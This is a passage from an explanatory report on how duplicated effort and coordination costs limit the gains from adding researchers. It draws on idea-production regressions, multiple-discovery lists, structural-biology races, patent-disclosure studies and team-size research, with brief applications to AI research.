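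There was little exact repetition. When Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as identical only if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said so, 87% to 96% of the ideas in each group were distinct. With a threshold of 50%, 69% to 87% were distinct. The group with the most repetition had the narrowest brief, technologies for university classrooms.

Kornish and Ulrich then estimated how many distinct ideas such a group could produce in total, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If someone keeps catching fish and throwing them back, the number of repeat catches indicates how many fish are in the lake. Kornish and Ulrich used the same equation as the random-choice model, but took the number of different ideas as known and solved for the total, M. They put M at about 1,100 for classroom technologies and between 2,100 and 2,700 for the four broader briefs. The margins of error are wide.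 For one set of student products, the estimate was 2,115, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333.

Repetition can be low in a sample of this size and still be high in a much larger one. In that set, 290 ideas included 271 distinct ones. If M, the total number of distinct ideas available, is 2,115, a thousand ideas would include about 800 distinct ones, and ten thousand would include about 2,100. The marginal λ for finding new ideas would fall from 0.93 at 290 ideas to 0.04 at ten thousand. This extrapolation assumes that every idea is equally likely to occur to someone. When Kornish and Ulrich let some ideas be more common than others, their estimates of M rose by 4% to 10%.

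The answer also depends on what counts as the same idea. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped the 290 ideas into broad categories, such as food and drink or travel, they found 88 categories and estimated that only about 103 existed. A different class given the same brief a year later produced many of the same themes in similar proportions. In both years, about 5% of the ideas were about bathrooms. So people working separately seldom produced the same product but often worked on the same need. This overlap may not be a bad sign, since other students rated ideas in large clusters as slightly more valuable in about half of the tests and significantly less valuable in none.

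The students' ideas were short descriptions of consumer products, which take minutes to write, and nobody had tried to build the products. Scientists may overlap more than the students did, because they read the same papers and use the same instruments, or less, because they can learn what others are doing and the students couldn't see each other's ideas.

### How far contests resemble research

Contests need problems that someone has already separated from the larger project. Terwiesch and Xu exclude highly complex problems with poorly defined boundaries, because coordinating the solutions would cost too much. Xconomy's *TopCoder* (2009) describes how TopCoder ran separate contests to specify a program, choose its architecture, and design and build each component. Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers behind the TopCoder study, told Xconomy that "the modularity of the problems is a hugely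 important thing". In research, dividing a problem this way is often a large part of the work, and contest results leave out most of that work.

Contests also need a reliable way to pick the winner. TopCoder's test suite could do this automatically, but it may take years to find out which of a hundred research proposals was best. If a judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain in the normal model halves. Choosing from a thousand attempts then gains 1.62σ, about as much as choosing from 12 with a perfect judge. There is more reason for optimism with heavy tails, because De Treville and colleagues find that errors of judgement then don't change the rate at which the expected best grows with the number of attempts.

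Some AI research comes close to meeting both conditions. A computer can measure the speed of a GPU kernel (a small program that does one calculation on an AI chip) or check whether a formal proof is valid. Wang and colleagues chose their tasks because a program could score every attempt. Choosing a research programme for the next two years is much less like a contest.

Boudreau and colleagues note that the problems they studied were much smaller than typical scientific ones and that longer projects involve teams and organisations. A contest also happens all at once, whereas researchers build on earlier results. In the model of research in rounds, a thousand attempts in a single round gain 3.24σ. Splitting them into ten rounds of a hundred, with each round starting from the best result of the last, gains about 25σ. But the ten rounds have to run one after another, so they take ten times as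 long as a single round.

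## Statistical estimates of the duplication exponent

To estimate λ from real research, economists compare how much research countries, industries or firms do with how much new knowledge they produce. Taking logarithms of the idea production function turns it into a sum:

ln(new knowledge) = constant + λ · ln(research effort) + φ · ln(existing knowledge)

Here φ is 1 − β, as before. A regression finds the λ and φ that best fit the data. Many studies count the patents filed in a year as new knowledge and all earlier patents as existing knowledge. Suppose two countries have the same number of earlier patents, but one has twice as many researchers and files 15% more patents a year. This pair alone would give a λ of 0.2, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15.

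Other studies use total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. The growth rate of productivity then goes on the left of the equation, and the coefficient on its level is −β. This version fails when productivity falls, as it did in the United States between 1976 and 1983, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) avoids this problem with a model in which productivity fluctuates randomly around the path the equation predicts.

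### The average of published estimates

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier estimates in a meta-regression, a regression whose data points are the results of other studies. The average λ was about 0.2. If that is right, ten times as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it four times as fast. Jones and Williams's model produced too much research only when duplication was extreme and interest rates were very high, and a λ of 0.2 would count as extreme duplication.

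The studies that Sequeira and Neves cite cover OECD countries, East Asian economies and regions of Europe, and their estimates differ widely. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals favour statistically significant results. This bias usually makes an average estimate too high.

Estimates of λ also depend on several choices made by the original researchers. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research by labour rather than spending. One likely reason is that researchers' pay rises with spending, so spending overstates the growth in research effort. If spending doubles and pay rises by 20%, the money buys only 67% more research. A study that uses spending would then estimate λ at 0.37 when its true value is 0.5.

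Estimates are also higher when a study includes international linkages. Small countries can draw on discoveries made abroad, and a study that ignores this attributes too much to their few researchers, which makes large research workforces look unproductive. Samples of rich countries alone give lower estimates. This could be because λ falls as research grows, as the random-choice model predicts, or because rich countries are too similar for a regression to detect the effect of research.

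Studies that use instrumental variables find higher values too. This technique uses only the variation in research that comes from an outside cause, such as a change in tax law, and it can remove the effect of errors in measuring research. Such errors pull the estimated λ towards zero, and do so much more strongly when research and existing knowledge rise together, because the regression can then use only the part of research effort that existing knowledge doesn't predict. If the two have a correlation of 0.97, that part is about 6% of the variance in research effort, and random errors with the same variance as that part would halve the estimated λ. So the true average could easily be well above 0.2.

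The companion study, Neves and Sequeira's *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018), found that the average φ is slightly below 1, which would mean that new patents rise almost in proportion to the stock of old ones. This result may be partly an artifact of using the patent stock to measure existing knowledge. A country that has filed many patents for decades, for whatever reason, will have a large stock and will probably file many more this year. The regression can then attribute the work of the country's researchers to the stock, which lowers the estimate of λ. Consistent with this, the study found that φ tends to be lower when existing knowledge is measured in other ways.

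*Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio* (Kortum 1993) examines a simpler indicator, the number of patents per dollar of research, using US data from 1957 to 1989. If patents rise as R^λ and nothing else changes, patents per unit of research change as R^(λ−1). With λ at 0.5, four times as much research would halve the ratio. But the ratio would also fall if ideas became harder to find or if firms patented fewer of their inventions, so a falling ratio doesn't establish that λ is below 1.

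### Two exponents that fit the same history

Studies that follow one economy or technology through time have the same problem as the Moore's law data, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose research effort grows 5% a year and technology 1.5% a year, roughly the American figures since the Second World War. These rates imply a ratio of 0.3, which is consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.33, but also with a λ of 0.3 and a β of 1.

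Over 40 years, research effort rises 7.4-fold and technology 1.8-fold. According to the first economist, the extra research alone would have made growth 7.4 times as fast, but ideas became harder to find, which slowed growth by the same factor. According to the second, the extra research alone would have made growth only 1.8 times as fast, and harder ideas cancelled that gain. Both predict growth of exactly 1.5% every year.

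They would disagree if research effort suddenly rose tenfold and then went on growing at 5% a year from its new level.

| | λ = 1, β = 3.33 | λ = 0.3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the jump | 1.5% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Growth just after the jump | 15% a year | 3% a year |
| Technology after 5 years, compared with no jump | 39% higher | 7% higher |
| Technology in the long run, compared with no jump | about twice as high | about twice as high |

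The long-run gain is the same because it depends only on the ratio. The first economist expects technology to be 50% ahead of its old path after about 8 years, and the second expects this after about 47. When the number of AI researchers increases suddenly, this difference in speed matters most.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, deal with the problem by assuming a λ of 1. Their conclusion that research productivity is falling sharply depends on this choice. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the conclusion rests on an equation in which economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers. For the American economy as a whole, a λ of 1 gives a β of about 3.1.

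As a check, Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 3/4. With the ratio of β to λ held fixed, β for the American economy falls from 3.1 to about 2.3, and the ideas behind Moore's law became about 9 times as hard to find instead of 18. With Sequeira and Neves's average λ of 0.2, β would be only about 0.6 and chip ideas would be less than twice as hard to find. Ideas get harder to find at any positive λ, but at low values most of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from crowding.

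These values of β also depend on how an economist measures technology, which, as Tadepalli notes, has no natural units. If one economist uses A and another uses A², the second will estimate a β half as large from the same data. This is one reason studies can find a β of 3.1 for productivity but a φ near 1 for patents, which implies a β near 0. The choice between A and A² doesn't change λ, but Tadepalli concludes that historical data identify λ only jointly with the other parameters.

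### What American productivity data can tell us

Real data are never perfectly smooth, so in principle the irregularities could separate λ from β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tried this with Bloom and colleagues' series for the United States from 1948 to 2014. Over this period, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research inputs grew 5.15%.

The two series have a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of observations for this purpose by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The 67 years of data are therefore equivalent to about three observations, and the idea production function has three unknowns even without random fluctuations.

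The best fit had a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. A 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.9, a range consistent with Sequeira and Neves's estimate of 0.2, with no duplication, and with large benefits from working in parallel. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slowed progress. The ratio of λ to β was much more stable, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06 once they excluded those six.

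Because Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject a λ of zero, they say that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all. Few people would conclude from this that research is useless, since productivity also depends on many other things, and a count based on spending on intellectual property may be the wrong measure of effort. But if a regression can't establish whether research affects productivity, it can't be used to estimate how much of that research is duplicated.

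### Chess engines and other software

Data from software are cleaner. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, send proposed changes to Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tests them. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day, and technology by efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and effort and efficiency didn't rise together as closely as in the American data.

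The estimated λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β was 0.48. This time λ was significantly different from zero (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the measurements and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were slightly better than those of a model in which progress did not depend on the number of tests.

This is the most precise estimate of λ for software, but it measures research input in tests rather than researchers. If developers submit their most promising changes first, extra tests will go to weaker ideas, and λ will be low even if nobody duplicates work. The pace of progress may also affect how much testing is done. Contributors might run more tests when they see an opportunity for fast progress, which would exaggerate the effect of testing, or when progress has stalled, which would hide it. Erdil and colleagues looked for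 an instrumental variable to address this but didn't find a suitable one.

A single large advance also affects the fit. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allows for occasional jumps, and they made sure that the 2020 jump fell in the first 80% of the data. If it had fallen in the last 20%, the comparison between models would mostly have shown which one happened to allow for large surprises.

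For four other fields of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of four to 21 years. They counted the people who had written papers in each field and used Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, meaning the values considered plausible beforehand. Their prior for λ was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7.

| What Erdil and colleagues studied | Measure of effort | Estimated λ | Range for λ | λ/β |
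|---|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 1.33 | −0.3 to 2.9 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 | 1.58 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 | 1.08 |

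The ranges are 95% intervals for the first two rows and 90% intervals for the others. The last four estimates of λ are all above 1, but they mostly reflect the prior, which the data narrowed only slightly, so they are not evidence that software researchers speed each other up. The data narrowed the range for λ/β much more. For computer vision, the 90% interval shrank from 0.03–37.5 to 0.8–2.4.

Estimates based on author counts depend on who is counted as part of the field. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess engines, where one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. Narrow groups tend to grow faster in a new field because they start smaller. If progress becomes 50% faster, with ideas no harder to find, while the narrow group grows eightfold and the broad one doubles, the estimated λ is 0.19 using the narrow count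 and 0.58 using the broad one.

### Estimates from AI laboratories

No one has produced a usable separate estimate of λ for AI research from historical data. The published figures are ratios of λ to β, often called returns to software research. Tadepalli compares several, including Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

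Tadepalli's own estimate divides the growth of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year. This gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.93 fits this ratio as well as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.28, so forecasters of AI takeoff have to choose λ on other grounds.

Even the ratio is uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli's main source for this progress covers April 2024 to November 2025, whereas the staff figures go back to late 2022. Computing power and the use of AI in research also grew quickly over these years. If they contributed to the progress, dividing it by the growth in staff alone overstates the staff's contribution.

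More years of the same trend would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would improve the estimate of λ only slightly. A sharp, unplanned change in the number of researchers at some laboratories but not others would help far more, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

### Which loss, and over what range

Even a precise λ would not show why extra researchers add less. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 could come from developers trying the same change twice, from extra developers working on weaker ideas, or from changes that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A shared list of failed experiments would help only with the first of these.

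The level at which a study measures research affects which losses it can detect. A study that compares small firms like those in Jones and Williams's model could report a λ close to 1, because the losses from each firm's duplication fall mostly on its rivals. A study of whole countries would include those losses but miss duplication between researchers in different countries.

Shortages of equipment can look exactly like duplication. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how easily researchers and research equipment can replace each other. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.7 to 0.8, where a value below 1 means that neither easily replaces the other. If the elasticity is 0.75 and people and equipment start out equally important, ten times as many researchers with the same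 equipment would supply only 2.5 times as much research effort, and no number of researchers could supply more than eight times as much. A study that counted only people would therefore estimate λ at about 0.4 even if no two researchers ever did the same work.

In most historical data, equipment grew along with the number of researchers. An estimate from such data would be too optimistic for a laboratory that added a thousand AI researchers for each human one without buying more chips for experiments.

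These estimates also come from increases far smaller than thousandfold ones. American research inputs rose roughly thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014, and the number of Stockfish tests rose about tenfold over the years that Erdil and colleagues studied. The American increase also took two generations, during which new fields opened up and gave the extra researchers different work, so an exponent estimated from it may be too high for a sudden jump.

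## Records of human duplication and natural experiments on disclosure

Regressions combine duplication with every other loss that comes with a larger research workforce. Duplicated work also leaves its own records, which scholars have been collecting for about a century.

### Lists of multiple discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection. These are multiple discoveries, in which two or more researchers or groups independently find the same result. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 examples, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264. Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the knowledge it depends on exists. Merton argued that many discoveries credited to one researcher would also have been multiples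 if others hadn't stopped work when they heard that the discovery had been made.

Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common duplication is, because nobody counted the discoveries that were made only once. Merton's 264 cases could come from 500 discoveries or from 500,000. The lists also over-represent famous results and bitter disputes, and they omit failed attempts. The number of cases also depends on how similar two results must be to count as the same discovery.

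The number of discoverers in each case is a little more informative. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally good projects at random, as in the random-choice model. About 368 projects get nobody, 368 get one researcher and 264 get two or more. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared this model with Merton's cases in 1963, using numbers that reproduce Merton's total.

| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton's list | Expected from random choice |
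|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The model fits well for discoveries with up to four discoverers, but Merton found far more with six or more than it predicts, so some discoveries probably attracted more researchers than others did. If the model were right, about 42% of the discoveries made would have been multiples. Merton's list can't confirm this because it doesn't count discoveries made by only one person, so there is nothing to compare with the model's figure of 368.

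The model could fit the data well even if multiple discovery depends on more than chance. Its researchers all choose from the same 1,000 projects because they share the same knowledge, and they pick among them at random. Researchers who overlap by chance can avoid it by telling each other their plans. If they overlap because they all see the same next step as the best one, they also need a reason to do something else.

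In a 1974 survey by Warren Hagstrom, cited by the economists Hill and Stein (2025) in *Race to the Bottom*, nearly two-thirds of scientists reported having been scooped at least once, meaning that someone else published their result first. Because this figure covers whole careers, it is compatible with a low risk per project. A scientist who has completed 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of being scooped, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

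### Who was racing whom in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, before they publish. Other scientists usually can't see the structure until two to six months later, at about the time the paper appears. A second team that deposits a structure of the same protein during those months must have finished without seeing the first team's result.

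Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Roughly half of those projects lost, so about 2.5% of all projects were complete when a rival's structure came out first. Another 1,778 teams lost earlier, after collecting their X-ray data but before depositing a structure, which brings the share of scooped projects to about 5%.

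The true figure is probably higher, because teams that gave up before depositing anything left no record, and Hill and Stein excluded near-ties and rival papers that a journal published side by side. But they counted two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences were at least 50% similar, so some rivals only partly repeated each other's work.

In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, studied the same complex of two proteins. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine's structure was deposited a week before Leiden's and released two months before it. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in a more specialised journal. The Leiden team noted that both groups had found essentially the same arrangement.

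Scientists who come second do much better than the loser in Loury's patent race, who gets nothing. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers over five years, or about 44% of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap arose because scooped papers appeared in less prominent journals. About 85% of scooped projects were still published, compared with 88% of winners. Reputation also affected how citations were divided. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, but a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

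Scientists overestimate both the chance of being scooped and the harm it does. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a promising project that was ready to submit. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27% and expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than its rival. The actual chance was about 3% for all projects and 8% for those most like the one in the question. Since researchers decide how hard to race based on what they expect, they may race harder than the real rewards justify.

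A team that hears of a rival's result early enough can change its project to repeat less of the rival's work. Teams that lost the race before depositing their structure took about 1.4 years longer to go from data to release than teams that lost afterwards. They were also more likely to put several structures into one paper, to write about how the protein works instead of only its shape, and to use a technique that starts from an existing structure, such as the winner's. But the comparison covers only teams that carried on, and others may have abandoned their work.

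### Rushed work that someone has to redo

Competition also affects how carefully scientists work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what researchers could know beforehand. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, which fits Hopenhayn and Squintani's prediction that researchers crowd into attractive problems. Teams also completed the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months faster, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality measures are objective, such as the finest detail the X-ray data can resolve.

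Adjusting for size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have less reason to rush, and the quality of their work fell less as the importance of the protein rose. Of their structures, 3% were in races, compared with 8% for other teams, partly because they chose less-studied proteins.

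Low quality leads to more repeated work later. Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could produce a good structure in a year or a rough one in six months. If it rushes, anyone who wants the good version has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. The two teams then spend a total of 18 months on a structure the first team could have finished in 12.

Between 13% and 40% of the X-ray structures in the data bank are repeats of earlier ones, depending on the definition. Hill and Stein estimate that improving on rushed work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The upper figure probably overstates the cost of rushing, because it includes about 34,000 repeats that didn't improve on the original's quality. Some of these may have been done for other reasons, such as studying the protein with a different molecule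 attached.

Only about 1% of the repeats in the broadest count came from late-stage races. Most repetition in this field is sequential rather than simultaneous. An estimate of λ based on the first year or two after a field grew would therefore miss most of the harm from rushing and would count the rushed structures as fast progress.

### What earlier disclosure changes

If researchers repeat each other's work because they don't know about it, earlier publication should reduce duplication. The American Inventors Protection Act allowed economists to test this. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under the act, it began to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Applicants could still choose secrecy if they didn't seek patents abroad. *Patent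 Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) estimates that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

In the 2022 working paper, Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office had always published applications after 18 months, so a change that affected only the US patents was probably due to the US disclosure law. For each patent, they measured how much its technical classification overlapped with those of patents that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Overlap fell by 2.1% among the most similar pairs, at the 95th percentile, but rose by 12% at the median. Inventors apparently moved away from their closest rivals' work and borrowed more from less similar work. This borrowing raised overlap in general, so the 2.1% probably understates the fall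 in duplication.

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, used a more direct measure. When patent examiners reject a claim because an earlier patent already covers it or makes it obvious, they record which patent blocked it. Patents filed just after the law took effect should block fewer later claims, because other inventors could read about them sooner. Patents filed in the month after the change blocked about 10% to 13% fewer claims in the United States, and 5% to 10% fewer in Europe, than those filed in the month before. Two other methods gave smaller reductions, and the full range was 2.9% to 14.3%. Patents whose applicants had chosen secrecy showed no significant change once Lück and colleagues matched them with similar earlier patents.

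A blocked claim doesn't necessarily mean that an experiment was wasted, because an inventor who read the earlier application might have done the same research and then left the claim out. Lück and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If that is what happened, the law mainly saved the time of inventors, lawyers and examiners. Total research spending didn't fall, and Hegde and colleagues found that spending rose at the firms whose fields had the longest delays before the law. This is consistent with firms moving money from repeated work to new work, but neither study observed which projects researchers dropped or started.

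Even if every blocked claim represented a wasted project, the gain would be modest. If a tenth of all projects repeat others and earlier disclosure prevents a tenth of those repeats, 91 of every 100 projects are new instead of 90. The law also left the first 18 months secret, so it could do little to keep two teams from working on the same invention at the same time.

### When a second attempt is worth having

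Some of this repeated work is useful as replication. Suppose a team that investigates a yes-or-no question gets the right answer 80% of the time. If a second team works independently and agrees, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. Agreement from a third team raises it to 98%. If the first two teams disagree, their disagreement reveals that at least one of them made a mistake.

Agreement between teams is weaker evidence when they can make the same mistake. Suppose each team is still right 80% of the time, but half of its errors come from a flaw in a method that both teams use. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is only about 86%. Repeating a result with a different method is therefore more useful than repeating it with the same one.

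*PLoS Biology* decided to consider scooped papers partly because a second team that reaches the same result has in effect replicated it. Second versions can also be better than the first. In structural biology, later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But counts of new patents or newly solved proteins leave out these gains, so a careful replication counts as a complete loss in estimates of λ based on them.

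### From repeated projects to an exponent

None of these studies estimates λ, because none measures what happens when the number of researchers changes. Hill and Stein compare winners with losers and important proteins with less important ones, while the patent studies compare periods before and after a law changed what inventors could read. λ depends on how the share of projects that repeat others changes as a field grows. If that share were 10% in every field, whatever its size, twice as many researchers would still make twice as much progress, and λ would be 1.

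The random-choice model can fill this gap if we assume that researchers choose projects at random. In the model, each share of repeated projects corresponds to a single marginal λ.

| Share of projects that repeat another | Where the share comes from | Marginal λ in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Structures that lost late-stage races | 0.97 |
| 5% | The same, plus teams that lost earlier | 0.95 |
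| 13% | Repeated structures, narrowest definition | 0.86 |
| 40% | Repeated structures, broadest definition | 0.54 |
| 65% | Share needed for a λ of 0.2 | 0.20 |

The last row uses the average λ from Sequeira and Neves's review of regressions. The visible overlap in structural biology is far too small to produce that λ. Even the 40% figure is too high for this purpose, because it includes structures that teams solved again years later, often with better results. Structural biology should also have more overlap than most fields, since everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved, each has one right answer, and teams keep their progress secret.

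The calculation leaves out projects that teams abandoned early, and there could be many of these. But if λ for research as a whole is close to 0.2, most of the loss must come either from duplication in those projects or from something other than repeated work, such as effort spent on coordination and shortages of equipment.

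## Coordination and information sharing in human groups

A group can lose output to coordination even when no two members do the same work. The best-known account of this loss is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), in which Fred Brooks drew on his experience managing a large software project at IBM. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) quotes Brooks's law as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

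### The arithmetic of Brooks's law

One drawback of adding people to a project is temporary. Newcomers have to learn it, and the people who know it best have to stop work to teach them. Suppose four people have three weeks of work left. Four newcomers join, need two and a half weeks to learn the code, and take up half of the original team's time until then. The project now finishes after about 3.4 weeks instead of three. If 30 weeks of work had been left, the same newcomers would have cut the time to about 17 weeks.

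Coordination also takes time for as long as the team exists. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible links between pairs, so the number of links grows much faster than the number of people. If each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it on each of their links, the group has n(40 − (n−1)/2) hours a week left for the work itself.

| People | Links | Hours left for the work | Marginal λ |
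|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 | −1.86 |

Forty people get as much done as 20 or 21 who never have to talk to each other, and each person added after the fortieth reduces the total. Duplication alone can't reduce it, because someone who repeats a colleague's work at worst adds nothing.

Few organisations let everyone talk to everyone. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 links between people instead of 4,950. If each link takes half an hour a week, the hundred people have about 3,500 of their 4,000 weekly hours left for other work. Without the teams, each person would spend more than 49 hours a week talking.

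A hierarchy like this works only if members of different teams seldom need each other. Modular design makes that possible because the designers decide in advance how the parts of a product will connect, so each team can change the inside of its own part without asking anyone. Research is harder to divide up in advance. News of a failed experiment also has to pass through two team leaders to reach a member of another team, so reducing coordination can lead to some repeated experiments.

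### What data on software teams show

Studies of open-source software have produced different results on whether output per developer falls as teams grow, partly because they looked at different projects. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* contrasts a study of 58 large projects, which found that output per developer falls, with a study of 164 randomly chosen projects, most of them small, which found that it rises. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study, limited to projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which total output grew faster than the number of contributors.

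Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle how team size affects productivity by using a more careful sample from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They excluded personal projects, copies and repositories that weren't software, which left 1.4% of the original 125 million. They sampled across the whole range of team sizes, from two developers to more than a thousand. The final sample had 201 projects and over 100,000 developers. Output per developer fell strongly as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which re-examines the study, notes that this result held across different measures of productivity. Gote and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in how developers work on each other's code, and show that careless sampling can make the relationship look positive.

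A fall in output per head means that λ is below 1, but it doesn't confirm Brooks's stronger claim that extra people can reduce total output. The size of the fall also depends on who counts as a team member, and Gote and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the past 294 days. Suppose ten regular developers each make 100 changes a year, and 90 occasional contributors join and make one change each. Output per head drops by 89%, and λ over that range is 0.04, even though nobody has slowed anyone else down.

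In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues randomly assigned 258 people recruited online to teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to map the damage reported in 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, in part because they chose easier and less productive subtasks. But members of larger teams collaborated more, and the teams of 32 did better than the same number of independent workers.

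This result is the clearest evidence that a group's gains from coordination can exceed its losses, though only four teams had 32 people. It doesn't show that 32 people did 32 times the work of one. People working separately on the same tweets will often find the same damaged bridge, so a team could outperform them even if it lost much of its effort to coordination.

### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

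Larger teams might also do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied 65 million papers, patents and software projects. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas and built on older, less popular work, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ideas. If so, a field that moved its researchers into large teams would concentrate them in fewer lines of work.

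The finding depends on a disruption index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means later scientists use the paper and ignore earlier work. A negative score means they mostly cite the paper together with the work it cites.

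Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, object that the disruption index falls as a paper's reference list gets longer, and larger teams cite more references. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 120 cite only its references. The index is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the paper had listed ten more references, and 20 of the 60 papers happened to cite one of those as well, 40 papers would cite only the paper and 40 would cite both. The index would then be zero, even though later researchers had used the paper in the same way.

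Huang and Xie first reproduced the advantage of small teams in disruption, using 47 million papers. When they then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. This measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old disruption index did.

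The criticism of the old index is convincing, but the evidence for the new one is weaker. A paper with a thousand citations will usually score well against a reference with a hundred, so the new index may partly measure fame. Prize-winning papers are famous, and large teams' papers are more famous on average. Huang and Xie cite earlier work in which the link between team size and disruption largely disappeared after adjusting for both references and citations. They also caution that large teams may differ from small ones in their topics and resources.

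Both sides' scores are per paper, so neither result is an estimate of λ. A team of ten that writes a somewhat more disruptive paper than a single author does may still have achieved less per person.

### When everyone copies the leader

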